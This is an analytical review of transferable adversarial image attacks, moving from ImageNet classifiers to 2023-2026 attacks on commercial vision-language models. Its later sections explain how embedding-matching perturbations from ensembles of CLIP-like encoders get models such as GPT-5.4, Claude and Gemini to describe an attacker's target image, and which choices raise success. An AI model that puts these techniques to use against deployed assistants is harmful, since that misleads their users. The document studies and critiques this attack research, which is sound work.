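Two networks can agree on the label of an altered image for different reasons. To look behind the label, Springer and colleagues repeated the idea of imitating one photograph, but measured the victim's features instead of its answer. They took a photograph x and an unrelated photograph y₀, and looked for the change δ, within the usual 16/255, that minimises

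‖ F(x) − F(y₀ + δ) ‖₂,

where F is the source model's second-to-last layer. If the source and victim models share features, the victim's own second-to-last layer should also respond similarly to x and the altered y₀. They measured this similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, and averaged it over 9,900 pairs made from 10 target photographs and 990 starting ones.

| Victim model | Standard source | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
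|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.486 | 0.333 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.672 | 0.726 | 0.679 | 0.584 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.203 | 0.086 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.613 | 0.566 |

The similarity rises and falls with ε much as the targeted transfer rate does, and ViT and CLIP again peak at a larger ε than the convolutional networks. This supports the view that slightly robust sources work because their attacks change features that the victims also use.

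Springer and colleagues argue that even when the target label transfers from one standard network to another, most of the victim's individual features hardly change. The transfer would then depend on a small set of shared features, perhaps a few that are very easy to disturb, and standard networks might have few features in common.

The cosines are hard to interpret by themselves because the table has no values for pairs of unaltered photographs. With the standard source, CLIP's similarity was 0.529 and VGG-16's was 0.333, yet in the label test CLIP gave the target label to only 0.4% of the images and VGG-16 to 40.0%. CLIP probably produces a fairly high cosine for any two photographs, so the values can be compared along a row but not between victims.

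A low similarity also doesn't prove that the networks share few features. The attack matches the source model's features through whatever changes to the image are easiest, and on a standard network those changes may exploit quirks of the kind Nakkiran isolated. The two networks could share many features that the attack left alone because they were harder to change. Adversarial training would then help by stopping the easy changes from working, even if it added no new shared features. The test shows only which features an attack on a standard network transfers, and these are few.

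### When the perturbation resembles the target

If targeted transfer requires patterns that many models associate with a class, people might recognise some of those patterns too. Zhao and colleagues observed that the perturbations from their attack can reflect the meaning of the target class. This led them to try making universal perturbations without any training images. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that pushes many different photographs towards the same target, so it has to supply most of the evidence for that target itself.

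The perturbation budget limits how much evidence of the target class fits into the image. For instance, the generator of Naseer and colleagues produces a picture with no limit on the change, and a later step then brings every pixel value back to within 16 grey levels of the original. Without a limit, an attacker could replace the photograph with a real picture of the target class, and every victim model would give the target label about as often as it recognises that class.

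Between these extremes, an image can contain visible evidence for the target and still show the original object. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (September 2026) explores this case. Its lower bound on the chance of targeted transfer, mentioned earlier with near targets, follows from two standard inequalities.

### A lower bound on targeted transfer

The argument compares every victim with an imagined ideal classifier, whose probabilities p* reflect what the image really shows. For an altered image x′ and target t, the ideal margin is

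m = p*_t − max p*_y, over all labels y other than t.

A victim v assigns the probabilities p_v to the same image. Its divergence from the ideal classifier is D_v = KL(p* ‖ p_v), and k is an upper bound on the average of D_v over all the victims the attacker might face.

The first step uses Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much two distributions with a given divergence can disagree about any one label:

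|p_v,y − p*_y| ≤ √(D_v / 2).

In the worst case, the victim gives the target that much less than the ideal classifier does, and gives the strongest other label that much more. Its own margin for the target is therefore at least

m − 2·√(D_v / 2) = m − √(2·D_v).

If m is positive and D_v is less than m²/2, this is above zero, and the victim gives the target label.

The second step limits how many victims can have a larger divergence. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative and averages at most k reaches a value a or more with probability at most k/a. Setting a = m²/2 gives a probability of at most 2k/m². All the remaining victims give the target label, so

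targeted transfer probability ≥ 1 − 2k/m².

Suppose k = 0.02. With an ideal margin of 0.5, the bound is 1 − 0.04/0.25 = 0.84, so at least 84% of victims give the target label. With a margin of 0.2, the bound is 1 − 0.04/0.04 = 0, which guarantees nothing. Because the margin is squared, halving it quadruples the share of victims that might fail.

An average divergence of 0.02 is very small. If the ideal classifier gives the target 75% and one other label 25%, a victim with that divergence gives the target about 66%. Real networks are usually much further from ideal. Suppose the ideal classifier is certain of the correct label on ordinary photographs. A network that misclassifies one of them gives the correct label a probability of at most 0.5, so its divergence there is at least 0.69. ResNet-50 misclassifies about 24% of ImageNet's validation photographs, so its average divergence would be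 at least 0.17. With k = 0.17, even the largest possible margin, m = 1, guarantees only 66%.

The proof also assumes that the same k holds for the altered images, which is a strong assumption because an attacker searches for images on which at least one model departs from the ideal classifier. In 2016, other models misclassified about 80% of Liu and colleagues' untargeted images. Most of those images presumably still showed the original object clearly, so the average divergence on them cannot have been small.

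### Are such images still adversarial?

The bound applies only if the ideal classifier already ranks the target class first, which rules out ordinary adversarial images. A photograph of a dog with an invisible perturbation towards "school bus" still shows a dog, so the ideal classifier ranks "dog" first and the margin for "school bus" is negative. When the bound does apply, the target is the best answer by the paper's own standard, so a victim model that outputs it has made no mistake.

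*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* combines 20 particular subjects, such as a certain dog or teapot, with 30 target classes from ImageNet. An image generator adds a secondary object to the background, and an attack then alters the whole picture to make ResNet-50 classify it as the target class. The added object belongs to the target class in some versions and is only somewhat similar to it in others. The paper tests the altered pictures on five other networks, including a transformer.

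When no object was added, ResNet-50 gave the target label to 93.3% of the pictures, but the other networks gave it to 0.2% on average. The target label was among the other networks' five highest-scoring labels for 2.2% of the pictures. This top-five rate rose to between 34% and 55% when the background contained an object of the target class, depending on how the object was added. With an object from a different class, it was 3% to 7%. Nearly all the published transfer results for these pictures are top-five rates, so they do not directly test the bound, which concerns the highest-scoring label.

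The paper argues that the pictures remain adversarial because people still see the original subject as the main one. Annotators chose the main subject of each picture from four labels, and a majority picked the original subject in 5,398 of 5,400 pictures. But they were not asked whether the picture also contained an object of the target class. In a photograph of a dog in front of a school bus, the dog is the main subject, but "school bus" is also a correct label for something in the picture.

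Before any attack, the other networks already had the target class among their top five labels for about 36% of pictures with an added object of that class. The attack raised this to 47%, averaged over the three ways of adding the object. The visible object could therefore account for about three quarters of the successes.

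## When the target is an image or a sentence: vision-language models, 2023 to 2026

The image models in the earlier tests answered with labels, but vision-language models, such as recent versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, can describe a photograph in a sentence. In the usual design, a vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, a projector converts these into a form that a language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. With no list of labels to aim for, the attacker picks a target image. The attack succeeds if the victim describes the altered photograph much as it would describe the target image.

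### Matching an embedding

A vision encoder can summarise the content of an image in a single list of numbers, its embedding. Images with similar content tend to have embeddings that point in similar directions. If f(x) is the embedding of image x and x_t is the target image, the simplest attack changes the photograph within its budget to minimise

1 − cos( f(x′), f(x_t) ).

This term is zero when the two embeddings point the same way. An attack on several encoders sums one such term per encoder. The approach resembles the 2019 attack that imitated one photograph inside a classifier, but the source models are usually encoders such as CLIP, which learned from captions instead of labels. Many vision-language models contain CLIP or a similar encoder.

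The approach dates from 2023. AttackVLM was the first attack to mislead open vision-language models with images made using such encoders, according to *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026). When Yuan, Mao and colleagues tried it on six recent commercial models, it succeeded on at most one of 100 images for each.

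### How similar is similar enough?

The 2026 studies score success in nearly the same way. The victim model writes a short description of the altered photograph and another of the target image. A second language model rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and the attack counts as a success if the score reaches a threshold, usually 0.5.

A score of 0.5 is a loose match. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a scale on which 0.5 to 0.7 means the descriptions have the same subject but differ in perspective or leave out details. Scores of 0.8 to 0.9 mean the same subject and highly related descriptions, and 1 means nearly identical content. If the target image shows a man surfing a large wave, "a surfer standing on a beach" might well pass a threshold of 0.5 but fail one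 of 0.8.

Wang, Ma and colleagues scored the same attacks at five thresholds, using 1,000 pairs of photographs and target images. The table compares the success rates, in percent, of their attack and M-Attack, a 2025 method that matches random crops of the altered image to the target.

| Victim model | Attack | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | M-Attack | 68.1 | 47.8 | 38.3 | 22.4 | 6.4 |
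| GPT-4o | Wang, Ma and colleagues | 92.5 | 81.4 | 73.7 | 54.3 | 20.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | M-Attack | 23.0 | 9.8 | 6.5 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Wang, Ma and colleagues | 60.8 | 40.8 | 31.8 | 17.7 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 | M-Attack | 27.9 | 14.4 | 11.0 | 5.7 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 | Wang, Ma and colleagues | 70.2 | 50.5 | 41.3 | 25.5 | 7.9 |

On GPT-5.4, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 cut the newer attack's success rate from 60.8% to 17.7%, lower than M-Attack's rate at 0.5. It also increased the newer attack's relative advantage, from 2.6 times M-Attack's success rate to about 8 times. Even a perfect attack would not always score 1, because two accurate descriptions of the same photograph can mention different things.

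No threshold corresponds exactly to the targeted transfer rate on ImageNet, because a description has to match the main subject of a whole scene rather than contain one exact label.

Chance matches are rare on most victim models. Attacks that hardly work give a rough baseline for how often they occur. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, four such attacks stayed at or below 2% on every victim except Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, where they reached 9% to 16%. The best attack on Gemma reached only 30%, so perhaps a third to a half of its successes came from the way Gemma describes images or from lenient scoring.

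### Results on commercial models

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) report the highest rates on recent commercial models in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They tested five models in August 2026, again with 1,000 pairs each and a threshold of 0.5. The table compares their attack with MPCAttack, the best earlier method on average, and the last column shows the new attack's mean similarity score.

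| Victim model | MPCAttack | Jia and colleagues | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% | 0.65 |
| Average | 45.2% | 66.7% | 0.54 |

The mean similarity is barely above the threshold, so a stricter threshold would remove many of the successes behind the 66.7% average. That average therefore doesn't show that the problem Liu and colleagues found in 2016 has been solved. For the six commercial models that Wang, Ma and colleagues tested, between 29% and 59% of the successes at a threshold of 0.5 were still successes at 0.8. If the same held here, the 66.7% would fall to roughly 20% to 40%.

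A larger perturbation budget does not explain the high rates, because all three studies allowed a maximum change of 16/255, the usual limit in ImageNet tests since 2020. Within a given test, however, the rates depend strongly on the budget. Yuan and colleagues tested 100 pairs on three commercial models and measured average rates of 4% at 4/255, 28% at 8/255, 60% at 16/255 and 80% at 32/255. Target transfer nearly disappears at 4/255, as it did between ImageNet classifiers in the July 2026 tests.

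An attack's success rate depends about as much on the victim model as on the attack itself. M-Attack succeeded three times as often on GPT-4o as on GPT-5.4. But newer models are not always harder to mislead, since every attack that worked at all did better on Claude 4.7 than on Claude 4.6.

Letting the victim model reason before it answered made little difference to the attack by Yuan and colleagues. The attack's success rate went from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 50.8% to 51.0% on Gemini 3 Flash. They conclude that the attack takes effect when the model perceives the image, and that further reasoning cannot recover what the encoder has lost. If so, transfer should depend heavily on how similar the source encoders are to the victim's encoder.

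### One source encoder or several

These attacks all use several source encoders at once, so the fair comparison is with the 2016 ensemble attack's 32%, not the 1.6% for single models. Yuan and colleagues also ran the attacks with only one of their three CLIP encoders. The table gives success rates in percent at a threshold of 0.5.

| Attack | Source encoders | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
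|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | One | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| M-Attack | Three | 23.4 | 49.2 | 26.8 |
| Yuan and colleagues | One | 6 | 23 | 14 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Three | 44.5 | 76.8 | 50.8 |

With one encoder, M-Attack averaged 1.7%, almost the same as the single-source rate in 2016. Adding two more encoders raised the average to 33%, although all three were versions of CLIP. The newer attack reached 14% with one encoder, so a better method also helped, but that was still far below M-Attack with three. The individual single-encoder rates are whole percentages, presumably from 100 pairs, so differences of a few points between them mean little.

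More varied encoders help further. Wang, Ma and colleagues added two encoders to M-Attack's three CLIP models: DINOv2, which learned from images without captions, and the encoder from a small vision-language model, InternVL3-1B. Across six open victim models, this raised M-Attack's average success rate from 56% to 68%. Their new attack reached 88% with the same five encoders, so in this comparison the better method helped more than the extra encoders.

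The extra encoders raised M-Attack's rate most on InternVL3-78B, a larger model from the same family as one of the new sources. The rate there rose by 23 points, from 43.1% to 66.1%, compared with 8 to 11 points on the other five victims. Two other older attacks also gained most on InternVL3-78B. This is the clearest sign in these studies that a source related to the victim helps targeted attacks transfer. But the increase on InternVL3.5-14B, a later model with a similar name, was no larger than on unrelated models.

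These figures also cast some doubt on one comparison by Jia and colleagues. They report giving the older methods the same five encoders that their own attack uses. Yet they measured 44.0% for M-Attack on InternVL3-78B, close to the 43.1% that Wang, Ma and colleagues found with three encoders and far below the 66.1% with five. The other two older attacks show the same pattern. Part of the new attack's lead over these methods may therefore come from its source encoders. MPCAttack normally uses all five, so the comparison with it in the table above is more reliable.

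### Two networks that compute the same function

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) wanted to explain why image attacks meant to elicit harmful text had transferred poorly between vision-language models. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, they use a short proof to distinguish encoders that differ in what they compute from those that differ only in how they represent it internally.

Suppose a network computes a single score

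f(x) = w · φ(x),

where φ(x) is its internal representation of the image, a list of H numbers, and w contains the weights that turn this list into the score. Now take any invertible matrix Q and build a second network with the representation φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights w̃ = Qᵀw. Its score is

w̃ · φ̃(x) = wᵀQ Q⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x).

The two networks give the same score to every possible image, including altered ones, so any change to the pixels has the same effect on both scores, however different the networks' internal numbers look.

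An attacker who could reach inside the network might add a change δ to the representation instead. This changes the first network's score by w · δ and the second's by

w̃ · δ = w · (Qδ).

The two effects are equal for every δ only if wᵀQ = wᵀ, which a typical Q does not satisfy. They can still be equal by chance for a particular δ.

Gupta and colleagues then calculate how much of an internal attack survives if Q is a random rotation or reflection. For a given length, the strongest change to the first network points along w. The ratio of its effect on the second network to its effect on the first is

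R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. The average of R is zero, because the change is as likely to lower the second score as to raise it. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is about √(2/(πH)), so it shrinks in proportion to 1/√H. With H = 512, about 3.5% of the effect survives. A much larger share is extremely unlikely. The bound that Gupta and colleagues prove puts the chance of keeping 20% or more at under one in 10,000.

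The first half of the proof extends directly to classifiers with many labels, as Stevinson and colleagues illustrated with rotated toy networks. Different internal coordinates therefore cannot explain why target labels fail to transfer. The networks must compute different functions, at least on the altered images, whereas the proof assumes they compute the same one.

Embedding attacks can still transfer even if the second half is true, because they change the pixels and use the representation only to measure progress. If one encoder's embeddings are a rotated copy of another's, the cosine between any two images' embeddings is the same in both, so an image that matches the target in one encoder also matches it in the other.

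### Ten networks with the same design

Gupta and colleagues also tested real classifiers. They trained ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy, changing only the random seed. Using one, three, five or seven of these networks as sources, they searched for a single perturbation that would make the sources give 20 images of one class a chosen wrong label. They counted a transfer only if another network gave the target label.

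The target label transferred well, with success rates on the other networks similar to or slightly lower than those on the source models. Adding source models had no apparent effect on transfer. A larger budget strengthened the attack on the source models but did not appear to improve transfer either. When Gupta and colleagues perturbed an internal layer instead of the pixels, the attack still worked on the source models but hardly ever on the others. The first layer was a partial exception, perhaps because the networks' representations have not yet diverged much there.

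The similarity of these networks would explain why this result looks like the opposite of the 2016 one, in which target labels almost never transferred from one model and an ensemble raised the rate twentyfold. All ten networks here had the same design, training set and ten labels, while the 2016 networks had several designs and 1,000 labels. Nakkiran had found with networks like these that an ordinary attack transfers its target label 52% to 82% of the time. Extra source models add little when one already captures most of what the others share.

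Gupta and colleagues also allowed very large changes for such small pictures, with maximums from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest of these is 64 grey levels and the largest would let the attacker replace the image completely. Many programs first divide pixel values by their standard deviation, in which case the range would be about 16 to 64 grey levels, still two to eight times Nakkiran's limit of 8/255. Such large limits also leave a universal perturbation room for patterns that any network trained on CIFAR-10 would recognise.

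### Shared encoders or better attacks?

The high rates on vision-language models could simply be due to the victims containing the same pretrained encoders that the attackers use as sources, or close relatives of them. The attack would then involve little transfer. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) criticise most earlier work on attacks of this kind for assuming such a match.

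Their tests are untargeted, so the rates are not comparable with those above, but they suggest that attacks transfer better between similar models. They made adversarial images using one CLIP encoder. The strongest attack misled LLaVA, an open model whose design is closer to the source, on 55% of the images, compared with 39% for Qwen2.5-VL and 41% for InternVL3. They also compared which parts of an image different encoders rely on most. The most important fifths of the image for CLIP and for SigLIP, another encoder trained on images and text, overlapped by 0.10 to 0.16 (shared area divided by combined area), while two fifths picked at random would overlap by about 0.11. Encoders with similar training can therefore rely on quite different parts of an image.

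A targeted attack can transfer even when the victim's encoder differs from the ones used to make the image. Yuan and colleagues made all their images on CLIP encoders and tested them on six open models with encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and AIMv2 families. The success rate was between 57% and 87% on five of the six, so at least some models without a CLIP encoder often described the target. Similar training may explain why the attack transferred between these encoders. An attack on an ordinary ImageNet classifier had made CLIP give the target label only 0.4% of the time.

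Common ancestry has a stronger effect than similar training. Gupta and colleagues found that changes to a language model's internal representation transferred well among models fine-tuned from the same starting point. These models' representations had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. Companies don't publish which encoders their commercial models use, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-5.4 or Claude shares an ancestor with the source models.

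Shared encoders are nevertheless a poor explanation for most of the improvement since 2023, because attackers had CLIP from the start. On the same commercial victims, AttackVLM almost never succeeded, while the attack by Yuan and colleagues succeeded 60% of the time on average. The encoders were the same in both tests, so the difference must come from the attack, including its use of several sources. Better methods also help when the sources stay fixed. When Jia and colleagues removed the random changes to brightness and colour from their attack, its average success rate on six commercial models fell from 85.5% to 67.5%.

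Similar encoders more plausibly explain why some victims are easier to attack than others, and why attacks of this kind can work at all. A direct test would use victims that differ only in their vision encoder and run the same attack on each, once with a related encoder among the sources and once without. The closest result so far is the 23-point gain on InternVL3-78B, but the attackers added a second, unrelated encoder along with the related one.
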